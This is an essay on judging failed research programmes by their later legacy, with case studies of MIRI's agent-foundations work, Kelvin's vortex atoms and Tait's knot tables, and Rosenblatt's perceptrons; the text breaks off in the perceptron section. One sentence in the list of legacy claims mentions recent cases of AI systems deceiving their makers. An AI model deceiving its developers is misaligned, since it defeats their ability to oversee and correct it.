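# Whether later legacy can justify early research programmes that failed

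## What it means to claim a legacy for failed research

A research programme is a series of projects with a common aim, usually funded for years to pursue that aim. Many programmes miss it. Their defenders tend to point to something that came later, such as a theorem that another field took up, a laboratory technique, a generation of students, or a warning that seems more justified now than it did then. A legacy claim is a statement that a programme was valuable, despite missing its aim, because of what followed. Such claims appear in histories of science, obituaries and appeals for money.

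A recent example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. From 2000 to about 2022 it focused mainly on technical research meant to let people build such AI without catastrophe; since then it has turned to warning the public and policymakers. MIRI (2025) asked donors for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. In the discussion under the appeal, a reader asked which past projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell, and, separately, which failed projects the staff could still justify on what they knew at the time. An employee, speaking for himself, answered that many ideas of the agent foundations team, which studies reasoning, decision and goals in idealised agents mathematically, "have become foundational to discussions of agency in the broader AI sphere". He added that a different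 research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had come to essentially nothing.

To show that the team's work was "foundational", somebody would have to find the later discussions, show that the people in them got the ideas from MIRI, and estimate whether they would have got them elsewhere. If all of that held, it would establish that the team contributed something, but not that funding the team had been a sensible decision. The employee's other example illustrates the difference, since by his own account a bet can be right and yield nothing.

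### Failure on a programme's own terms

A programme fails on its own terms when it does not reach the aims its founders stated at the time, whatever else it produced. Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022), in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, use nearly the same definition. They distinguish significant failure from everyday laboratory mishaps, such as a badly calibrated instrument, which researchers fix or work around. In their account, failure becomes significant when a project or a whole programme ends short of its goals and no further step could repair it. They also acknowledge a weakness in this definition, since people who see failure coming often change their goals. A programme could never fail if its leaders kept rewriting its aims, so the standard has to come from early documents.

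Researchers and their colleagues may also disagree about whether a programme failed. Joseph Weber reported in the 1960s and 1970s that his apparatus had registered gravitational waves. Other physicists concluded that it was not sensitive enough and that his signals were far stronger than theory allowed, but Weber stayed convinced. A defender of Weber can shift between claiming that he succeeded and claiming that he failed fruitfully, which need different evidence. Max Delbrück, by contrast, agreed with everyone else that he had not found what he was looking for, a biological counterpart to Niels Bohr's complementarity principle. Under that principle of quantum physics, light appears as a wave or as a particle depending on the experiment, and never as both at once. Delbrück hoped to find the counterpart in the way living things reproduce, but Watson and Crick's structure of DNA gave a biochemical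 answer instead.

Several other endings can be mistaken for failure. Researchers may abandon sound work. Physicians in the early twentieth century, for example, investigated bacteria as a cause of peptic ulcers, but the idea fell out of favour for decades before researchers found that bacteria cause most ulcers. A programme may also run out of money, which is little evidence about the merit of its aim. But a lack of funds does not explain why MIRI scaled back its alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021–2022, because it had just received major support in 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024).

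Refutation is different again, because disproving a hypothesis can be a programme's aim. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, whose planners expected to learn a great deal whether the machine found the Higgs boson or excluded it. Physicists call an argument of this form a "No-Lose Theorem". If the collider had excluded the Higgs, the theory that predicted the particle would have been in doubt, but the search would still have achieved its purpose.

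### Six kinds of legacy claim

Much of what defenders point to is by-product, meaning a result, tool, dataset, institution or trained person that a programme produced without aiming at it. But some claims concern things less tangible than that. Six kinds recur:

- A result. Peter Guthrie Tait drew up tables of knots in the hope that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, and mathematicians kept the subject after physicists dropped the atoms.
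- A tool or method. Defenders of the American search for human cancer viruses say that its laboratory methods sped up later work on HIV.
- Trained people and institutions. Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, a state programme of the 1980s, credit it with a cohort of computer scientists.
- A question posed. The MIRI employee's remark is mostly of this kind, since he credits the team with ideas that others now use when they discuss agency.
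- A path ruled out. A biologist could say that Delbrück's fruitless search spared others the trouble of repeating it.
- A prediction borne out. People who warned early that AI systems would deceive their makers now point to recent cases of deception.

An outsider can check the traces left by results, tools and people. It is harder to credit a programme with ruling out a path, because this saves other researchers time only if they hear about it. Lehmann and colleagues accept that a failure can be a real contribution, but only if the failure and its causes become known and change what other researchers do. The studies they review give reason to doubt that this happens often, since negative results take longer to be published and are cited less, especially in biology and medicine.

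Unlike the other items in the list, a correct prediction may not have caused anything. It is a reason to listen to the forecaster next time, but it counts as a contribution only if somebody acted on it.

### Five tests

Five tests distinguish legacy claims backed by evidence from mere praise. The aim test is the easiest because it requires only archival research into what the founders wrote at the time about what the programme would achieve. A proposal, budget request or founding paper counts as evidence if it is dated and specific enough to compare with what happened. Later recollections alone are not enough. A defender who says the real purpose was always to train people needs an early document that names training as an aim. If one exists, the trained people are a partial success rather than a by-product.

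The path test requires a documented chain from the programme's output to the later result. The link can be a later paper that uses a specific theorem from the programme, software that reuses its code, or a researcher who took its method to another laboratory. It is not enough that the later result resembles the programme's work or came after it. A citation in a paper's introduction is almost worthless as evidence if the rest of the paper doesn't depend on the cited work.

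Chains of this sort are hard to find in AI safety, where people worked out many ideas in blog posts and conversation. In one forum thread, *like Bostrom's influential Superintelligence*, participants try to work out which ideas in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* were his own and which came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They can only offer a "reasonable guess" that Bostrom discovered many of the big ones, and note that the chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion contains many terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's earlier posts. The two men had been arguing with each other for years before the book. If interested readers can only guess at the origins of the ideas in one famous book, a claim about the origins of a whole field's vocabulary needs more evidence than one person's impression.

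Even with a complete chain from the programme to a later result, we still need to ask whether the result would have come anyway, and if so, from whom and how much later. This is the substitute test. It measures counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. The mathematician Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes and largely endorses a passage in which Bostrom puts the idea in terms of time. On Bostrom's account, a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so its value is the value of having the information in the meantime. He allowed that even a slight gain in time can be immensely valuable if people use the result at once. If the result serves as a foundation for further theory, he thought the gain matters greatly only if that further work is both important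 and urgent. Calling a result "foundational" does not establish what was built on it or whether anyone needed that work soon.

A long record of failed attempts by others is good evidence that a result came much earlier than it otherwise would have, while independent discovery at about the same date is evidence that it came only slightly earlier. The rule has an awkward consequence, which Häggström raises himself. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as three other mathematicians. If the proof would have taken another ten years without either team, the two teams together gained ten years, yet the rule gives each a contribution of zero because removing one team alone would change nothing. One repair is to average over the two orders in which the teams might have entered the field. The first to enter would gain ten years and the second none,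 so each gets credit for five. That is a fair way to share the praise, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a second team when the first is already at work still needs the original figure of zero.

A reader of Häggström's post made a different complaint, asking who could work out beforehand which delays in research matter. The reader's example was Google's early search ranking, which rested on a theorem in matrix algebra that was about a hundred years old. Google would have been unaffected if the theorem had arrived fifty years later, but not if it had arrived two hundred years later. Häggström replied that research priorities are decisions under uncertainty like any others, and that giving up is no answer. A legacy claim is easier to assess, because the date of first use is on record by the time the claim is made. Having the theorem earlier adds no value for the years before anyone used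 it, unless the theorem was valuable in itself.

The cost test sets the contribution against the money, people and harm that the programme cost, and against the alternatives. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the substitute test. A programme costs 100 and misses its aim, but yields a by-product worth 20 a year. People use the by-product for 30 years, so its total value is 600, and a defender could say that the programme repaid its cost six times over. Now suppose that another group would have produced the same thing 3 years later, and that its usefulness would have ended on the same date. Without the programme the world gets 27 years of use, worth 540. The programme's credit is the difference:

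20 × 3 = 60, not 20 × 30 = 600.

On this by-product alone the programme lost 40. It would have needed a lead of 5 years to break even.

Even a lead of 8 years, worth 160, would only show that the programme was better than doing nothing. According to Duerr and Fischer, a project is more worth pursuing than a rival if it has a larger expected gain for the same effort, or needs less effort for the same expected gain. Usually both gain and effort differ, and somebody has to weigh them. Their rule is for choosing projects in advance, but anyone defending a programme in retrospect should make the same comparison, using actual gains instead of expected ones. Almost nobody does, because the rival project usually never ran.

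The remaining test is selection, meaning whether somebody picked the case because it ended well and whether the person making the claim gains from it. A claim does well if the case comes from a full list of comparable programmes or if the speaker has no stake in the answer. It does badly if an interested party offers a famous example. The MIRI remark appeared under a request for money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the total raised at $3,409,437 including matching funds, about 56% of the target. Most of the planned work was communication and governance, so praise for the old mathematicians also served to recommend a largely different activity. This doesn't make the remark false, but a donor should want evidence from another source.

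Complete lists of failed research are hard to find because failures tend to disappear from the record. Lehmann and colleagues looked for them among 4,367 completed projects under European and American schemes for risky research. They searched for projects with three publications or fewer, checked several databases, and then read the principal investigators' publication lists by hand. They found 30 promising candidates for failed projects. The search was designed to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing many real failures, so the number can't be used to estimate how often risky research fails. But it gives an idea of how much work it takes to find failures that nobody has written up as a success.

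A second illustration, again with invented numbers, puts a figure on how little the bare claim is worth. Take 100 failed programmes, of which 20 contributed something to later work. People later call 90% of the contributors foundational, which makes 18. They are generous, and also call 60% of the 80 non-contributors foundational, which makes 48. A listener who hears the word is therefore dealing with one of 66 programmes, of which 18 contributed:

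18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27%.

A listener should put the chance of a contribution at 20% before hearing the claim and at about 27% after. If people had called only 10% of the non-contributors foundational, the chance after hearing the claim would be about 69%. The label's value as evidence therefore depends on how often a community gives it to programmes that contributed nothing. In this example, the absence of the label is more informative than its presence, since only 2 of the 34 programmes that nobody calls foundational contributed, or about 6%.

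### Contribution and justification

All this concerns the programme's contribution, meaning what it caused. Whether the programme was justified depends on whether starting it was reasonable, given what its founders and funders could have known. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish accepting an idea from pursuing it. According to Duerr and Fischer, accepting a theory requires evidence that it is true or that scientists may treat it as true, while pursuing it requires only good reason to think that further work will be worth the effort. That depends on how valuable the possible outcomes are, how likely the work is to reach them, and what it will cost. A programme can therefore deserve funding even when most people involved doubt that its central idea is right.

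Suppose the founders of the programme that cost 100 had good reason to see a one-in-five chance of achieving a main aim worth 1,000. The expected gain was 200, so starting was reasonable unless a better option was available. Neither the later failure nor the by-product worth 60 changes that. If the evidence had supported only a one-in-fifty chance, the expected gain would have been 20, and the decision would have been bad even if an unforeseen by-product later brought in 600. By-products count in the original calculation only at the value someone could reasonably have expected at the time.

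A successful by-product of a failed research programme encourages two biases. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, makes the founders look far-sighted. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out and not by what people knew when they made it, makes their gamble look sound.

*What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on which research is worth pursuing, starts from the common view that promise matters more than past success, since a new programme has no successes yet. It then takes up a challenge to forward-looking justification that goes back to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. People judge a proposal by the theories of their day, but the research may overturn those theories. Galileo's programme, for example, fitted badly with the accepted knowledge of his time. On this argument, only the finished research could supply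 the right standard, so nobody can tell that a programme was worth pursuing except in retrospect.

If that is right, legacy claims are the only justification research can have. The essay replies that funders can judge whether an experiment is likely to settle a question without predicting a discovery. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be profitable, but there are good grounds to expect the large fusion experiments to help answer that. This reply works best for programmes with a well-posed question, and Feyerabend's point keeps some force for programmes whose founders were still working out what to ask. But funders have to choose beforehand, so they can't use a standard that applies only afterwards. Such a standard would also count a lucky gamble and a well-judged one as equally good decisions whenever their results were equally valuable.

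## Vortex atoms and the mathematics of knots

Few legacy claims are better documented than the one linking the mathematics of knots to a failed theory of the atom. In the 1860s many scientists who believed in atoms pictured them as tiny, perfectly hard balls. William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, disliked this picture because it explained so little, including why sodium glows yellow or why gases are springy. He proposed that every atom is a whirl in a fluid that fills all space. The theory failed, but it led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to tabulate knots, and knot theory is now an active branch of mathematics. Silver, a mathematician who has written on its history, considers it only a mild oversimplification to say that the two men "were responsible for modern knot theory".

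### Atoms made of whirling fluid

The mathematics came from the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1858 worked out how vortices behave in an ideal fluid, meaning an incompressible fluid without friction. A vortex here is a thin tube of fluid spinning about its own centre line. Helmholtz proved that such a tube always consists of the same portion of fluid and never stops spinning. Its strength is also the same at every point along the tube and at all times. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, a detailed history of the theory, gives the rule as:

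cross-section × angular velocity = constant.

Van der Laan (2012) explains in *The Vortex Theory of Atoms* that a vortex tube can't taper off in the middle of the fluid, because its spin would have to become infinite as its width shrank to nothing. The tube must either end at a wall or close on itself, so in a fluid without walls it can only form closed loops.

Tait translated Helmholtz's paper, and in January 1867 he showed Thomson what such loops look like. He cut a hole in one end of a box, stretched a towel over the other end, filled the box with chemical fumes and hit the towel. Smoke rings shot across the room, bounced off one another and quivered like rubber. When the two men tried to cut a ring with a knife, the blade passed through and the ring joined up again. Friction in the air eventually destroys a smoke ring, but by Helmholtz's theorem a ring in an ideal fluid would last for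 ever.

*On Vortex Atoms*, which Thomson read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh that February, called Helmholtz's rings "the only true atoms". The theorem implied that they were permanent. They could also take many forms, because a tube can tangle with itself or with other tubes before it closes. In an ideal fluid no strand can cut through another, so each type of knot or link would keep its identity for ever and could stand for a chemical element. The tubes would also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element emits particular colours of light. Thomson suggested that sodium, whose yellow light consists of two close lines, was a pair of linked rings.

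Thomson offered little evidence for any of this, and Silliman, in *William Thomson*, a 1963 history of the episode, describes the support in the paper as sketchy. But the idea had a real appeal, which James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist of electromagnetism, explained in 1875. Other atomic theorists could invent a new force whenever they met a new fact. Thomson's supporters could not, because in his theory the laws of fluid motion determined everything once the vortex was spinning.

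### What the theory never explained

Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the vortex atom theory if it could not explain gravitation. Thomson said in 1881 that it would remain a dream until it explained chemical affinity, electricity, magnetism, gravitation and inertia. It never explained any of them, so it fails the aim test by their own standard. The most serious attempt to explain gravitation came from William Hicks, a mathematical physicist in Sheffield, who imagined hollow vortices pulsating in step. His equations gave an attraction, but in general they also implied a "negative" matter that would repel ordinary matter.

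Gases were a worse problem, because here the theory's best feature counted against it. Physicists can measure how much heat a gas takes up at constant pressure and at constant volume. In the standard theory of gases the ratio of the two depends on n, the number of independent ways in which a molecule can hold energy:

ratio = (n + 2) / n.

Experiments on gases with two-atom molecules gave a ratio of specific heats of about 1.41, which corresponds to roughly five degrees of freedom. A vortex can vibrate in endlessly many ways. These vibrations were meant to produce the spectra, but they also make the number of degrees of freedom enormous and the predicted ratio close to 1. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that such atoms would soon turn all their energy of motion into internal vibration, which would have undermined the theory of gases.

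J. J. Thomson, who was no relation and later discovered the electron, tried to get round this in a prize essay on vortex rings by denying that energy spreads evenly over all the vibrations. But a vortex ring slows down as it gains energy, so his theory implied that molecules move more slowly in a hot gas than in a cold one. The engineer Osborne Reynolds objected that sound travels faster in hot gas, and that it can't travel faster than the molecules that carry it. The essay did better in chemistry, where J. J. Thomson calculated that up to six vortices spaced around a circle are stable and seven are not. This agreed with the fact that no known gas had one atom holding more than six others. But his scheme also implied that an atom of nitrogen or phosphorus could bind only one other atom, which chemists knew was wrong.

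By 1888 physicists had published over a hundred papers on the subject, according to van der Laan. That year the Irish physicist George FitzGerald reviewed the theory in a lecture that van der Laan says reads as if FitzGerald were starting from scratch.

### Why physicists gave it up

In the popular account, an experiment ended the vortex atom theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and found none. An American Physical Society (APS) profile of Tait claims that this proved there was no ether, and that vortex atoms could not work without one.

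Kragh also puts Thomson's change of mind at about 1887, but the reasons Thomson gave were different. He had tried for years to prove that a simple vortex ring is stable, and eventually concluded that it is not. Kragh suspects that Thomson had not proved this either, but had only failed to prove the opposite. Thomson also found that the theory did not help with crystals, electricity, chemistry or gravitation. In a letter to an American colleague, published in 1898, he wrote, "With great regret I abandon the idea that a mere configuration of motion suffices".

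Physicists at the time did not take the Michelson–Morley experiment as proof that the ether did not exist. FitzGerald and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving bodies contract, which would hide the motion. Hicks, who still had vortex atoms in mind as a picture of matter, disputed that explanation in 1902. Michelson himself called the vortex theory "most promising" in 1903, sixteen years after the experiment that supposedly ended it. Kragh describes the theory's end as "abandonment by exhaustion". J. J. Thomson had dropped it by about 1890, and Kragh knows of nobody who developed it after a paper by Hicks in 1898.

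Thomson's defenders can't credit him with ruling out an approach, because when one kind of vortex failed, the theory's supporters could always move on to another. They had hollow, spherical and spiral vortices to choose from, as well as sponges of tiny vortices.

### Tait's tables and conjectures

Tait began serious work on knots in 1876, and wrote in his first major paper that Thomson's theory had led him to them. Some elements have spectra with too many lines for a simple ring, so their atoms had to be complicated knots. But if complicated knots existed in nature, simpler ones should too, and Tait wondered why there were not far more elements. To pursue that question, he needed to know how many knots there are.

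Mathematicians join the ends of the string so that a knot can't come undone, and count two knots as the same if they can turn one into the other without cutting the string. A flat drawing of a knot has crossings where the string passes over itself. The knot's crossing number is the fewest crossings any drawing of it can have. A plain ring has crossing number 0, and the simplest real knot, the trefoil, has 3. There are only seven knots with up to six crossings.

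Tait represented drawings of knots as sequences of letters. He started anywhere on the knot, followed the string round, and named the crossings at the first, third and fifth steps A, B and C, and so on. The string passes through each crossing twice, once at an odd-numbered step and once at an even-numbered one, so the trefoil becomes A C B A C B. The same letter can't appear twice in a row, because that would represent a loop that a single twist removes. This rule leaves 1 possible arrangement for three crossings, 13 for five, 579 for seven and 4,738 for eight. Many of these are impossible to draw, and many others represent the same knot as another arrangement, so somebody had to check them by hand.

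Tait reached seven crossings this way and then ran out of time. His *On Knots. Part II*, read in 1884, extended the census to eight and nine crossings with the help of results by Thomas Kirkman, a clergyman and mathematician. According to Silver in American Scientist (2006), Kirkman also sent a list of ten-crossing knots that was full of duplicates. Tait weeded them out, and a list by Charles Little, an engineer and mathematician in Nebraska, helped to expose one remaining error. Kirkman then sent 1,581 knots with eleven crossings, and Tait decided he had spent enough time on knots.

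Tait had no rigorous way to show that two entries in his tables were different knots. If he tried and failed to turn one drawing into the other, he counted them as different. But the work gave him an intuition for knots, and he made several conjectures about alternating ones, in which the string passes alternately over and under itself all the way round. One was that an alternating drawing has the fewest possible crossings once any that a simple twist can remove are gone. Another was that any two such drawings of the same knot differ only by flips of part of the drawing. Gresham College's *Peter Guthrie Tait* notes that his conjectures stayed unproven for over a hundred years. Mathematicians finished proving them in the 1990s.

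### What would have been missing without the atoms

Silver's claim is about a whole field, which began before Thomson. In 1833 Carl Friedrich Gauss showed how to calculate the linking number, which counts how many times two closed curves wind round each other. His student Johann Benedict Listing, who coined the word "topology", published an essay that dealt with knots in 1847. Tait had never heard of the essay when he started, and nobody at a scientific meeting in 1876 could give him a reference. He got hold of it only after a hint from Maxwell, and found that Listing had anticipated many of his results.

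Listing's essay had been in print for almost thirty years and had made so little impression that a professor working on the same subject didn't know it existed. It is hard to believe that the essay was about to start a field by itself. Independent discovery in this case therefore suggests that the second discoverer added a lot, although it usually suggests the opposite.

Maxwell is a more plausible substitute. He had his own reason to care about linked curves, because Gauss's integral also describes the magnetic effect of a current in a loop. He was playing with knotted curves in 1867. But Silver thinks this interest probably grew out of Thomson's theory and Tait's influence, so Maxwell's case is weak evidence of what would have happened without vortex atoms. He also published nothing on knots.

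The strongest evidence against Silver's claim comes from the next century. To prove that two knots differ, mathematicians need an invariant, a quantity that is the same for every drawing of the same knot. If two drawings give different values, they show different knots. Silver credits the methods of Henri Poincaré and James Alexander with allowing mathematicians to confirm, by the 1920s, that Tait's tables were essentially right. These methods came from the general study of shapes and spaces, and there is no obvious reason why that study would have been delayed without vortex atoms. Knots are a natural subject for such methods, so some kind of knot theory would very probably have existed by the 1930s even if Thomson had never proposed his theory of atoms.

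The tables have a better claim. Nobody else was making them on that scale, and Kirkman and Little joined in because of Tait. Without him the job might have waited until topologists wanted examples to test their invariants on, which would make the tables about fifty years early, though for much of that time nobody could check the entries. A topologist of the 1920s without Tait's tables would have had to compile some. *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom* says Tait worked on them for ten years, so a fair guess is that they saved several years of tedious labour, in addition to whatever interest they stirred up before then.

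It is harder to give the conjectures separate credit. Anyone who drew hundreds of alternating knots would have had a good chance of noticing the same patterns, and having the conjectures in the 1870s probably did not hasten proofs that came a century later. Silver's statement is therefore about right for the tables but too strong for the field.

Fluid dynamics also benefited. While working on vortex atoms, Thomson introduced circulation, a measure of how fast the fluid turns around a closed loop, and proved that in an ideal fluid it never changes for a loop that moves with the fluid. He said he had done the mathematics to illustrate his hypothesis about matter, so the link to vortex atoms is again clear. But here there was a stronger alternative route to the same mathematics. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, finds that British researchers pursued vortex mathematics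 in two settings, Thomson's atoms and Maxwell's use of vortices as an analogy for the electromagnetic field. Maxwell's analogy would have kept some of them working on vortices even without Thomson's atoms.

### Descent and resemblance

Some physicists go further and suggest that Thomson was partly right about matter itself. This suggestion is easier to judge if we separate descent, where later researchers took an idea or method from the earlier work, from resemblance, where the later theory merely looks similar. Of the two, only descent can support a claim that the earlier work contributed, because a theory that merely resembles an earlier one might have looked the same without it.

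The vortex atom's clearest influence on later physics was through J. J. Thomson. In 1904 he proposed an atom with electrons arranged in rings, and he adapted the calculations from his vortex essay to test which arrangements were stable. Kragh's claim that the vortex atom was indispensable to the discovery of the electron in 1897 is more doubtful, since the 1897 paper doesn't mention vortex atoms, and Lorentz developed a theory of electrons on the Continent, where physicists had mostly ignored vortex atoms.

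The British physicist Tony Skyrme's work is a mixed case. Around 1960 he described particles such as protons as twists in a field that fills space. A whole number counts how often the field wraps around, and no smooth change can alter it, much as no smooth change can untie a knot. Skyrme acknowledged Thomson's vortex atom as an inspiration, so his model partly descends from it. *On Vortex Atoms*, an entry in the online reference work nLab, argues that Thomson would have seen Skyrme's picture as confirming his basic intuition. He might have, but the details don't match. Skyrme's twists are not closed tubes of fluid, and his model doesn't make each element a different knot. His number counts protons and neutrons together, while the element depends on the protons alone.

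Other cases are weaker still. Ludwig Faddeev and Antti Niemi opened a 1997 paper on knot-like structures in fields with Thomson's proposal. Kragh sees real influence there, though an opening reference can't show that by itself. Vortex rings also occur in superfluids, which flow without friction, but those fluids are made of atoms, whereas Thomson proposed that atoms were themselves vortices. APS suggests that with string theory physics has "in some sense come full circle", but the resemblance is very loose.

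### The price of the theory

Work on the vortex atom theory required few resources, so even a modest by-product could justify it. Kragh estimates that about 25 scientists contributed to the theory or advocated it. If each had given it a quarter of their time for ten years, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be about 60 working years, mostly spent on pen-and-paper mathematics.

The case is also famous because Tait's work on knots helped found a branch of mathematics. The statistician Karl Pearson spent years working out, in considerable mathematical detail, a rival theory in which atoms were points where ether squirts into space. It attracted almost no interest, and nobody credits it with founding a field. Any estimate of how often beautiful but mistaken physics proves useful should include Pearson's theory as well as Tait's knots.

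Thomson's decision to pursue vortex atoms in 1867 looks reasonable. The work needed few resources, the hard-ball atom explained very little, and he could already see that the vibrations of a vortex posed "an intensely interesting problem of pure mathematics". By 1881 Tait and the physicist Balfour Stewart were writing that vortex atoms might be valuable for improving mathematical methods even if they did not exist. They were appealing to the programme's legacy before it had ended, so some mathematical benefit should count in judging the original decision, though nobody in 1867 could have counted on knot tables. The case for continuing was weaker by the 1890s, when the physics had stalled and the mathematics was the main remaining justification. That was apparently enough for Hicks, who was still publishing on vortex rings in 1923, by which time physicists were describing atoms with quantum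 theory.

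## Perceptrons and the later success of neural networks

Knot theory outlived a mistaken theory of matter, but in the perceptron's case the failed idea itself came back. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, set out to build machines that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, which he based loosely on nerve cells. By 1970 most researchers in artificial intelligence thought this approach was a dead end. Such machines, known as neural networks, now underlie almost all leading AI systems, and the perceptron has become the field's favourite example of why people should be patient with ideas that aren't working.

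### How a perceptron learns

A perceptron decides by adding up evidence. Each input x is either on (1) or off (0) and has a weight w, which can be positive or negative. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold t:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t, and 0 otherwise.

A trainer shows the machine examples and supplies the right answers. When the output is right, the weights stay as they are. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the machine adds each input to its weight, so the same example scores higher next time. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts each input instead. Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", firing when at least one input is on. Its weights start at 0, and for simplicity its threshold stays at 0.5. The trainer turns on only the first input. The sum is 0, so the output is wrongly 0, and w₁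 rises to 1. Turning on only the second input raises w₂ to 1 in the same way. The unit now gets all four combinations right.

According to the perceptron convergence theorem, if any setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, the perceptron learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem guarantees nothing when no such setting exists, and it doesn't guarantee that learning will be quick.

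Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, had a 20 by 20 grid of inputs as its retina. The grid fed 512 "association units", each connected to at most 40 of the 400 inputs, and these units fed 8 output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the perceptron project, announced it to the press in July 1958 with a simulation on an ordinary computer. The simulated perceptron was shown squares on the left or right of its field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) collects the coverage that followed. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt told the newspaper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call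 out their names, and that instant translation of speech was only one difficult step further.

Rosenblatt later blamed the press for the hype, but in 1959 he himself wrote that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". His 1962 book was far more careful and listed fifteen unsolved problems. One weakness was already present in the demonstration with the squares. The machine grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it found no similarity between a square on the left and a square on the right. When Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, no perceptron could recognise people or translate speech, so the programme had failed by its 1958 aims.

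### What a single layer cannot compute

For many tasks no correct setting of the weights exists. The simplest is "exclusive-or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit would have to meet four conditions:

- both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on, output 1: w₁ > t
- only the second on, output 1: w₂ > t
- both on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all the conditions.

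One extra unit is enough to compute exclusive-or. This "hidden" unit sits between the inputs and the output, fires only when both inputs are on, and has a weight of −2. If the inputs have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, a single active input gives a sum of 1 and the output fires. With both inputs on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output doesn't fire. Olazaran points out that J. K. Hawkins used the same example in a 1961 review, though popular accounts often present exclusive-or as the discovery that killed the perceptron in 1969. Hawkins also wrote that networks with enough layers could compute any logical function, and that nobody had a general method for training the layers in between.

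An association unit that looks at two inputs can detect when both are on, so a perceptron with such units can compute exclusive-or. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, therefore asked in *Perceptrons* (1969) how much of the picture a single association unit would need to see for a given task. They called the largest number of points that any unit looks at the order of the perceptron. Some tasks that sound hard need only a low order. For example, a perceptron can check that a figure has no dents by looking at three points at a time, because a dented figure always has two points with a gap on the straight line between them.

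Parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even, is the general form of exclusive-or. *Perceptrons* proved that to compute it, at least one association unit has to be connected to every point on the retina, which defeats the purpose of combining many small pieces of evidence. The Mark 1's units had only 40 connections each, so none could have covered the whole retina.

They proved a similar result for connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. For units that each see only a small patch, the argument takes a few lines. Draw a long figure in two pieces, such that a change at the left end would join them, and so would a change at the right end, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. No unit can see both ends. Let S be the machine's weighted sum minus its threshold for the original figure, and let a and b be the amounts that the left and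 right changes add. Then

S ≤ 0, S + a > 0 and S + b > 0.

It follows that S + a + b > 0, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, now applied to a picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that recognises connected figures needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program can recognise them with very little memory.

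Minsky and Papert also had a low opinion of the convergence theorem. A machine that tried every possible setting of its weights would eventually find a correct one too, so the perceptron's merit depends on how much faster it finds one. They found that for some geometric tasks, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weak defence of it as a machine meant to read handwriting. Block's better point was that Rosenblatt's group had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step.

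Minsky and Papert had no theorem about the next step, networks with several trainable layers. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. The later argument about their book is mostly about this guess.

### How the failure became official

Much of the field had already moved to other work by the time the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had built similar machines, spent years looking for a way to train several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and by about 1966 he had moved on to antennas and signal processing. A group at the Stanford Research Institute was stuck on the same problem when its money ran out at about that time. It hired a former student of Minsky's and went into robotics, using the rival approach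 of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

Rosenblatt carried on, but with less and less support. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at ONR, remembered that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums "well before" the book. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that required military research to have direct military relevance. The accounts differ on how much money Rosenblatt had and when he lost it, but neither man blamed Minsky and Papert.

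The book still mattered, partly because its arguments had circulated long before 1969. Minsky had published some of them in 1961 and debated Rosenblatt at conferences. He and Papert began their joint project in about 1963. Minsky recalled that perceptron researchers were seeking money for bigger machines that didn't seem to be leading to progress. Papert later admitted to some hostility and to wanting to stop the waste of funds.

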